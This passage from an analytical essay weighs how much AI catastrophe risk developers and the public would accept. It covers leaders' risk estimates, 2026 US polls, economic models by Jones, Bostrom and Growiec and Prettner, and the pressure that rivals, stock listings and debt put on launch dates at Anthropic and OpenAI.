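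Other leaders have warned strongly without giving a number. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" in 2017. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom", including a later one of 10% to 30% for Musk, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. It warns that "doom" in such lists can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human power. AI researchers disagree just as widely, and "Estimating the size and direction of the bias" discusses their answers.

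Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to all such figures. He argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one, yet the public takes a senior scientist's "10%" as an expert measurement. This is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's figure as a fact about AI, but a weaker objection to using it as evidence about Hubinger, because people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are guesses.

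### What going ahead reveals

A leader who names a probability and carries on has revealed something about his threshold, but only after allowing for what he thinks would happen without him. In the running example, *B* is 1 and *L* is 100. Let *p* be the total chance of catastrophe, from anyone's AI, if the developer goes ahead, and let the rival risk, *q*, be the total chance if it holds back and others continue. Going ahead then makes sense for the developer only if its private prize, *V*, is at least

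(*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*) / (1 − *p*).

The table gives the smallest prize that would explain a decision to go ahead, using the two ends of Amodei's range for *p*.

| What the developer expects if it holds back | Prize needed if *p* is 10% | Prize needed if *p* is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 10.1 | 32.3 |
| Others build, with a 5% risk | 5.6 | 26.9 |
| Others build, with a 15% risk | None | 13.5 |
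| Others build, with a 25% risk | None | None |

If nobody else would build the technology, a developer that went ahead despite a 25% risk of catastrophe would have to value winning 32 times as much as the whole benefit that everyone shares. But a developer with no wish to win might go ahead at the same risk if the danger would be just as great without it. If Amodei believes, as he says, that Anthropic lowers the overall risk, we can't infer how much risk he would accept from his decision to continue.

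In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic would accept less risk than it does now if its rivals would stop too, though the company gave no number.

A long-run estimate like Hubinger's also covers many decisions. A developer could reach a total risk of almost 10% through ten models that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each of those ten decisions would still be too risky for the public. If each model brings only a tenth of the benefit, the public's threshold for each is 0.1/100.1, or about 0.1%. A developer will accept far too much risk if it weighs all the potential benefits of AI against the danger of only its next model.

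### What pollsters have asked the public

Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and more want to pause its development than continue it. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Given a choice about what to do next, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits.

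Other polls that autumn used different questions and found similar attitudes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

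None of these polls asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept, and neither did earlier surveys. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) gave people a slider from 0% to 100% and asked for the likelihood that AI "leads to human extinction" in the next decade or two. It then asked whether to accelerate progress in AI, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Surveys like these record people's beliefs about the danger and how fast they want AI to progress, but not how much risk they would accept before wanting it slowed.

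In the Public First poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk and still did not choose to pause. Some of them may need to see a much higher risk before they would support a pause. Others may have meant a very small risk by "moderate", which could be 1% to one person and 30% to another.

People also want to slow AI down for reasons other than catastrophe. In the survey that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Someone who expects AI to take his job assigns a lower value to *B* in the formula, so he could want a slower pace even if he thought extinction impossible.

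Competition from rivals makes the public's answers harder to interpret, as it does Amodei's. A person who chooses a pause may assume that China would pause too. Slightly fewer than half of those surveyed thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, so the public seems less persuaded than AI companies by the argument that someone worse would otherwise build the technology. But pollsters did not ask people to choose between a dangerous American AI and a more dangerous Chinese one.

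Americans seem to judge AI leaders' honesty about the danger separately from their intentions. In the Public First poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, and 26% considered such warnings marketing. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners should respond in roughly this way in the Crawford–Sobel model, where a biased speaker's alarming statements are easier to believe than reassuring ones. This response also helps explain why 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

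### How much risk more wealth can justify

There is no poll on acceptable risk, so the best available estimates of the public's threshold come from economists. Charles Jones of Stanford asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) how large a chance of extinction faster growth could justify. He starts from what Americans will pay for safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times what the average person consumes in a year.

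The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number that Jones writes as γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the last and well-being approaches a ceiling.

If γ is 2, a year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and a year with unlimited wealth is worth only 7. A person who expected living standards to stay the same without AI would stand to gain 1 from unlimited wealth and lose 6 from extinction, so they would accept an extinction risk of up to 1/7, or about 14%. Jones assumes that ordinary growth would continue at 2% a year without AI. After discounting the future, that growth provides half of the gain, so his threshold is half as high, at 7.1%.

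The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking for different benefits, according to Jones's model. Halving mortality means cutting the yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
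| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or below, people accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1. But even when γ is 1, a small change in the risk can reverse the decision. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, a result Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, he found surprising. If the risk is 2% a year, they never use the AI. Their lives are worth six years' consumption to them, so a 2% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption, which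 exceeds the 10% gain.

Jones points out that rich people should be less willing than poor people to take such gambles, since they have less use for more money and as much to lose. In his model with a γ of 2, someone who consumes 100 times the average would accept a risk of only about 0.05% for growth of 10% a year, compared with 4.9% for the average person. If wealth were the only benefit of AI, the founders of AI companies should be far more cautious than the public.

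Longer life changes this, because extra years do not lose their value as a person gets richer. If AI would also halve mortality, the same rich person would accept a risk of about 25%, close to the average person's 29%. So a billionaire who wanted to live to 200 could rationally accept the risk at the top of Amodei's range, and so could most other people if they expected the same benefit. If only the billionaire expected it, he and the public would differ in their beliefs about medicine.

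Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do a similar calculation and get much lower thresholds. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk is about 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

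Their lowest thresholds depend on a questionable assumption about the value of life. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for an average American. Few people spend money on safety as if that were true. Jones's thresholds are better grounded because he fits his model to what people pay for safety.

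Jones's thresholds may still be too high for extinction. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument for that feeling: a group can recover from scattered deaths by having children, but not from losing everyone at once.

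### Risks that people choose and risks that others impose

People accept far larger risks when they choose them. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates Americans tolerated from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, with those from sources they could not easily avoid, such as electric power. For a similar benefit, they accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from the activities they chose.

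This matters for Jones's thresholds because economists usually estimate the value of life from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, and workers choose those risks. Suppose the public weighs a loss that someone else imposes ten times as heavily as one it risks by choice. With a γ of 2 and unlimited wealth on offer, the public's threshold falls from 7.1% to about 0.8%. With Starr's factor of 1,000, it falls below 0.01%. The founder of an AI company has chosen the gamble, so his threshold stays at 7.1%. The founder and the public therefore have different preferences, which is a source of sender bias in the strict sense.

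Starr's factor is too rough to take literally. He inferred it from the risks people tolerated, and they may have tolerated some only because they did not know about them or had no alternative. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic later argued that dread and the potential for catastrophe explain part of what looks like a dislike of imposed risk. Extinction from AI would be imposed, dreadful and catastrophic, so it hardly matters here which of these people object to most.

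Nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on the risk a company can impose. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. The added risk comes to about one chance in two million a year. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, or 20,000 times as much.

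The comparison with nuclear plants is unfair to AI in one respect, because a town could get a single plant's electricity elsewhere, while AI might cure diseases that nothing else can. Starr found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so a technology ten times as valuable could be acceptable at 1,000 times the risk. To justify 20,000 times the risk by that rule, AI would have to be about 27 times as valuable to the people it puts at risk as a nuclear plant is to its neighbours. Many people would believe it is. But the nuclear goals limit deaths near one plant, and they do not cover anything like the loss of all future generations.

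Critics of AI companies also object that nobody asked the public. Growiec and Prettner call a decision by a few political leaders or chief executives a "dictatorial" way of combining people's preferences, since it could make humanity appear far more willing to gamble than the average person. Coxon makes the same complaint in the phrase about "our lives."

A defender can answer that no important technology has ever had everyone's consent. Stopping AI would also impose a loss on people who had not agreed to it, such as patients who will die without a new treatment. And voters in a democracy can elect a government that forbids dangerous AI, so if their government allows it, they have consented in some sense.

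That last point is currently weak in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear of helping China, and that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI. But an election settles many issues at once, and few Americans think either party is better on AI. The argument about patients is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that founders should make the choice, because patients could say for themselves how much risk they would accept.

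### Are founders and staff unusually bold?

Many people suspect that AI companies attract people who enjoy risk. Growiec and Prettner write that the public appearances and careers of chief executives suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They give no measurements to support this, and nobody seems to have tested the risk tolerance of a frontier developer's founders or staff.

If the suspicion is right, the effect could outweigh the caution that wealth should bring. In Jones's model, someone with a γ near 1 who consumes 100 times the average would still accept a risk of about 25% for growth of 10% a year. That is about five times the risk an average person with a γ of 2 would accept.

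But people who take bold risks with money may not be as willing to risk extinction. A founder who loses his savings on a failed company can start again, whereas extinction is permanent. Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that nobody knows how people's attitudes to gains and losses in consumption relate to their caution about existential risk. Even in Fernández Domingos and Han's racing experiment, general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

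The safety-minded staff at these companies also count against the claim. Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, and State of AI describes the company as deliberately recruiting people who take extinction seriously. Such people have high estimates of *p*, and many joined because the danger frightened them. Hubinger's figure also counts against the expectation, based on the unilateralist's curse, that companies simply collect optimists.

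Selection continues after hiring, though. Among employees who all put the danger at 10%, those willing to accept the least risk have the most reason to leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". A company that recruits worried people and then loses the least risk-tolerant of them could end up with staff who are more alarmed than the public and also more willing to go ahead. Their warnings would be sincere, but listeners could infer very little from them about when these employees would stop.

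Staying at an AI developer does not prove that someone is more willing to accept catastrophic risk. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safe, so the two could be equally unwilling to risk extinction and still make different choices about whether to stay.

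## How delay and future people are weighed

Jones's thresholds come from comparing a world with advanced AI to one that never builds it. Most proposals to slow AI would only delay it, so a developer and the public can also disagree about how much safety a year's delay must bring to be worth having. Their answers depend on three attitudes that people often lump together as "discounting":

- impatience for its own sake, which economists call pure time preference: caring less about a benefit just because it comes later
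- the weight a person gives to people who are not yet born
- personal urgency, the wish to enjoy the benefits within one's own life

A patient woman of 75 may still want a cure for Alzheimer's disease this decade because she doesn't expect to live to see the next one. Her grandson may be impatient about everything and still care a good deal about the 23rd century.

### The price of a year's delay

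Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, out of a world population of about 8.3 billion.

If advanced AI would end most of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75% of people now alive, while extinction would kill them all. Someone who cares only about people now alive would therefore accept about 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk to avoid a year's delay. They would wait if a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it would cut it only to 9.5%.

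Someone who also counts future generations would accept less risk, because people born in later centuries lose little if AI arrives a year late but would never live if humanity went extinct. If all future people together matter nine times as much as everyone alive today, the acceptable risk falls from 0.75 points to 0.075.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took this reasoning much further. He estimated that each second's delay in settling the galaxies around ours forgoes about 10²⁹ possible lives, counting minds simulated on computers, or more than ten trillion if only biological humans count. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. By his calculation, cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one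 percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

The figure of 0.75 points depends on several assumptions:

- AI would end most deaths soon after it arrived, and nothing else would do so in the meantime. If it ended only half of them, the figure would halve.
- Someone who dies during the delay loses as much as someone who dies in an extinction. Most people who die in any year are old, so this is plausible only if AI would restore their health and give them many more years.
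- When one developer waits, the cures wait too. If a rival would deliver them on the same date, holding back costs no lives.
- A 1% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 1% of the population, which is also how Jones treats extinction.

Bostrom's 10 million years also leaves out the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Suppose that nuclear war, pandemics and the like carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a well-behaved AI would end them. To avoid a year's delay, someone who cared only about future generations would accept about 0.1 percentage points of risk from AI, compared with 0.85 for someone who cared only about the living. If the other dangers came to 1% a year, the figures would be about 1 and 1.75, which are proportionally much closer. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs AI against such background dangers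 and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even riskier gambles.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom sets future generations aside and considers what timing would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then increase people's expected lifespan as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the chance of extinction would have to be below 33%.

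A choice between now and never flatters the gamble, because people could also launch later, when AI was safer. Bostrom therefore works out how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AI, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *a* the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of extinction. In his model, waiting stops being worthwhile once that chance has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *a*).

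Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a launch threshold of 18.6%. If the risk started at 50%, the launch would come after about nine years, with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

That result depends heavily on Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, more than three times today's 0.75%. At today's rate, the same world would wait about 20 years, until the risk had fallen to 6%. Bostrom's rate overstates deaths over the next few years, but today's rate is too low for a long delay, because the people now alive would grow old. A sensible answer probably lies between the two.

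Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good once superintelligence is ready to launch, since researchers could then test the real system. He suggests moving quickly until that point and being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as shifting the work to less scrupulous developers or becoming a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

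In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's years of healthy life but not most of what they want, which for many includes a future for humanity after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but he is surely right that many people would find the offer bizarre.

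Häggström was also shocked to see such an argument from Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Bostrom had already written in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that someone who cares only about existing people should emphasize speed more, because those people must survive until the benefits arrive. His two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay critical of *Astronomical Waste*, objects to the idea that extinction matters so much morally that AI is exempt from the ordinary tools of policy analysis.

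### Impatience can favour waiting

Impatience can be a reason to delay AI or to hurry it, depending on how AI would change people's lives. If AI would make life longer but no better, most of the benefit lies centuries away, and an impatient person hardly values it. Extinction would take away the next few decades, which matter more to them, so they have reason to wait. If AI would also make life much better, they have reason to hurry, because each year of delay is a year without that improvement.

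The table extends Bostrom's formula to both cases, again with a death rate of 2.5% and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. It gives the chance of extinction at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Life after AI | No impatience | Impatience of 3% a year | Impatience of 33% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer but no better | 18.6% | 15.1% | 5.3% |
| Longer and twice as good | 18.9% | 24.7% | 41.2% |

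The 33% is the average yearly discount rate in a review of experiments cited by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in *The Paradox of Doom*, although estimates vary enormously. Economists who model whole economies usually assume about 5%. So two people who agree on every fact about AI and care only about the living could still accept very different risks. Predicting which of them would accept more risk would also require knowing how good they expected life with AI to be.

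The timing of the danger also matters. Bostrom's model places all of it at launch. Growiec and Prettner's earlier paper on the economics of p(doom) also includes an extinction risk that grows over time. A more impatient planner would give up less to avoid such a risk, because the worst of it lies far in the future.

*The Paradox of Doom* argues that the danger of extinction itself makes people more impatient. Let *m* be the chance that an individual dies in a given year and *M* the chance that humanity does. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), because either event would prevent her from enjoying it. Someone who cares just as much about her descendants, in a family of constant size, multiplies it only by 1 − *M*, because children replace the relatives who die unless humanity goes extinct. If *M* is 1% a year, roughly what Hubinger's estimate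 implies, a benefit 30 years away keeps about 74% of its value. If *M* is 3%, it keeps only 40%.

The paradox is that people who come to see extinction as more likely care less about the distant future, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. If this is right, AI leaders who sincerely expect disaster could be more short-sighted than members of the public who never think about it. But Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk, so the paradox applies mainly to those who doubt that a delay would make AI safer. In a close race, patience may not matter much, since Tan's cancellation result holds however patient the players are.

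### Are developers in more of a hurry than the public?

How urgently a person should want AI for their own sake depends on their age and health. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country at 0.05% to 0.08%. On selfish grounds, that person should accept less than 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk to avoid a year's delay, while a patient with a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept about 10. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, when a healthy American's yearly risk of death is well under 0.5%. If they cared only about their own survival, they should be more willing to wait than the average person.

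The same is probably true of their staff. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, and such people are far more common among the public than at AI companies.

Amodei's urgency is also about other people. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. There is no reason to doubt that this experience moves him, and it could make each year of delay seem worse to him than to someone without it. Some of the difference may be one of belief, though, because a person who doubts that AI will soon cure cancer sees less harm in waiting.

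Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. He points to the last line of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, "We have no time to lose." A wish for glory is part of the private prize, *V*, even when it sounds like urgency about helping patients.

In the September essay, Amodei nevertheless argues for gaining an extra year or two for safety work. For someone who cares only about people alive today, a two-year delay is as bad as adding about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, and two years of work would remove a quarter of it, the delay lowers the risk by 2.5 points, which outweighs the harm of waiting. Both this person and someone devoted to future generations would therefore support the delay, so Amodei's call for it reveals little about how he weighs living people against future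 ones.

Concern for patients also doesn't explain well why Anthropic's wait is only 14 days. By the same calculation, delaying the benefits of AI by 14 days is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 0.03 points, and a 90-day delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.2 points. Patients would lose even less if only Anthropic waited, because other companies would keep working on cures. Fear of falling behind those companies explains the short wait better.

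Other evidence suggests that developers may be less hurried than the public. Several of Anthropic's founders and early employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members give great weight to the far future, and people with that view should accept less risk than the public to avoid the same delay. This component of the sender bias would then have the opposite sign, and listeners would need to discount the developer's alarming statements instead of its reassuring ones.

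Someone's ties to a movement are weak evidence of their values, especially when its members disagree. Concern for the far future can also make a developer hurry, because it increases the extra value the developer places on beating a less careful rival, which Tan calls the "saviour premium".

It is hard to tell how much the public values future people. Most Americans want AI to slow down, but they may want this entirely for their own sake. In 2019 Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that killed 80% of humanity and one that killed everyone. When asked plainly, most people did not think that losing the last 20% made a bigger difference than losing the first 80%, but most did when told that the survivors would go on to have a long and much better future. People's answers evidently depend on which future they imagine, and AI developers spend much more time than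 most people imagining a good one.

### How to find out

It is therefore unclear whether attitudes to time make developers bolder or more cautious than the public. A survey could help settle this by putting the same questions to the public and, anonymously, to developers' staff. It would have to stipulate the facts so that differences in belief could not affect the answers. For example, it could ask respondents to assume that launching AI now would end most deaths from disease but carry a 5% chance of killing everyone, and then ask how low that chance would have to be after a year's delay for them to prefer waiting. Someone who cared only about the living would answer about 4.3%, while someone who cared mostly about future generations would accept a figure just under 5%.

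Varying the question could separate the three attitudes. If respondents became much less cautious when told that enough people would survive the catastrophe to rebuild, that would show concern for future people. If they no longer wanted to hurry when told that the cures would come too late for them and their families, they had been thinking of their own lives. If they still wanted to hurry when told that nobody would die during the delay, that would show impatience.

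A medical breakthrough would test developers' conduct in a similar way. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. A developer that was hurrying to save patients should then offer to wait much longer before launching its most dangerous models. If it kept to its old schedule, it was probably hurrying for another reason, such as the private prize or its investors' short horizons (discussed in "Launch dates, funding and stock listings").

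## Launch dates, funding and stock listings

A developer and the public can agree that an AI model is worth releasing but disagree about whether to release it this month. A delay hurts the developer at once, because customers go elsewhere, some staff leave for a company that is ahead, lenders ask for better terms and the share price falls. More testing makes everyone slightly safer, but nobody will know if it prevents a disaster.

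Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a conflict over a launch date at a company that has promised customers a new model and reserved the computers to run it. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees that a delay would leave the quarter short of revenue. The model could be released before those tests are done even if none of them opposes safety.

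### One release with unfinished tests

Suppose a launch is due next week, but the remaining tests need another four weeks. There is a 0.2% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe, and the tests would catch half of such flaws in time to fix them. As before, *B* is 1 and *L* is 100. A risk of 0.2% is well below the threshold of about 1%, so both the developer and the public want the model released eventually.

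Finishing the tests would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 0.001 × 101, or about 0.1, to either side. People can use the previous model in the meantime, so the public loses little by waiting, say 0.01, and would finish the tests.

The developer also loses *K*, the part of its private prize that a delay puts at risk. If no rival is close to a launch, *K* might be 0.05. The developer then loses 0.06 in total by waiting, which is less than the 0.1 it gains, so it waits. Suppose a rival then announces that it will launch a better model next week. Customers who are choosing a supplier this month may sign with the rival, and some will never come back. If *K* rises to 0.2, the developer would lose 0.21 by waiting, so it launches on time, even though the model and its dangers are the same as before.

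More generally, if the tests would reduce the chance of catastrophe by δ and the delay costs everyone *C*, the developer waits only when

δ(*B* + *L*) > *C* + *K*.

For the public, *K* is zero. In the example, the public would wait four weeks if that reduced the risk by more than 0.01 points, while the developer facing a rival's launch would need a reduction of more than 0.2 points.

Experience is unlikely to correct this, because managers who skip such tests will avoid a catastrophe 998 times out of 1,000. Those who insist on finishing the tests will lose customers every time and find a catastrophic flaw only once in 1,000.

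Unfinished tests also leave room for interpretation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors kept building. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

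The developer's bias changes over time because *K* does. In a quiet month, the developer in the example could sincerely promise never to launch before finishing its tests, but it would want to break that promise in the week of its rival's launch. An assurance that a model is safe therefore deserves less trust in launch week than at a quieter time.

Developers lose more by waiting when releases are frequent. Four more weeks of testing use up about 8% of a model's time ahead of its rivals if that lead would last a year, but 40% if it would last ten weeks. Gallagher describes two Google releases in February 2026 that were a week apart. Models released so close together may be similar enough for some test results to carry over, but someone has to check that they are.

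### Who can hold up a launch

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But Sharma notes that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much the same danger.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which makes the trust a sensible body to ask. They should lose no money if the company misses a revenue target, so their *K* is close to zero. But in an ordinary release, the final decision belongs partly to a chief executive who is also responsible for revenue. The trust can elect a majority of the board, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch a week away.

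Sharma recommends that companies decide in advance who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and that anyone who overrides a pause record the reasons before the launch. He also wants boards to budget for holding back a release by having the finance chief estimate, before they approve a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, cash and staff pay.

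### Could Anthropic and OpenAI afford to wait?

Anthropic's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count and $750 billion by Mills's. Either figure is more than eleven years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mills reports that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Failing to meet certain obligations could also trigger defaults under other agreements and put the company's access to computers at risk.

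Some of this spending is less fixed than it looks. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors traces Anthropic's contracts through other companies' filings. One contract commits Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A 20-year lease on a data-centre site in Kentucky looks harder to cancel.

Anthropic could probably pass Sharma's 90-day test. Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand, and its adjusted operating margin implies third-quarter costs of about $15 billion. Delaying one model would not stop all revenue, but even if it did for 90 days, Anthropic would use up only roughly a ninth of its cash. The greater danger is to its growth, because it cannot pay for $800 billion of computing over the coming years at today's revenue.

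OpenAI seems to have less room than Anthropic to release a model late. According to Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets*, it has $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations, which are fixed while its revenue is not. OpenAI can manage this as long as its growth accelerates, but in June The Decoder reported that it was making heavy losses and that ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled.

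### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors can now react within minutes when it delays a model. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe even if it had made the right decision. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its most capable models.

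These investors cannot order a launch, because the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But even with the founders in control, a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep employees who own shares.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It had aimed to list in the second half of 2026 but was soon leaning towards 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn* reports that Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price, and that shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell by as much as 13% on the news. Postponing a share sale rather than a model release is little evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety, but the fall in SoftBank's shares shows how quickly an AI company's backers can lose money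 when a date slips.

A company preparing to list its shares also has a reason to be careful, because a serious accident could ruin the sale. That reason is strongest for accidents that would become public before the listing. A flaw that might cause trouble three years later will not lower the first-day price unless investors know about it.

### Debt and the cost of delay to everyone else

Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud-computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion.

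The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". capefearadvisors describes one example, in which a company set up for the deal bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, most of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so it has helped fund the payments that cover the cost of its chips.

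The Bank warns that lower expectations of AI revenue could strain these commitments. A long pause by a leading developer might lower those expectations. Lenders, chipmakers and landlords therefore have a reason to want new models released on time, and they can press the developer through the terms they offer.

So does the public, to some extent, because many people's savings are in the same shares and bonds. In the example, finishing the tests was worth about 0.1 to the public. If the financial damage from a delay raised *C* from 0.01 to 0.11, the public would prefer to skip the tests too. Its interests would then be closer to the developer's, but only because delay had become more expensive, since the model would be just as dangerous as before.

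### Launches that ran ahead of safety rules

Launches that seem to break a company's safety rules are easier to find than proof that a deadline was the reason. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Her examples are useful, but a group that looks for violations will not count launches where a company kept its word.

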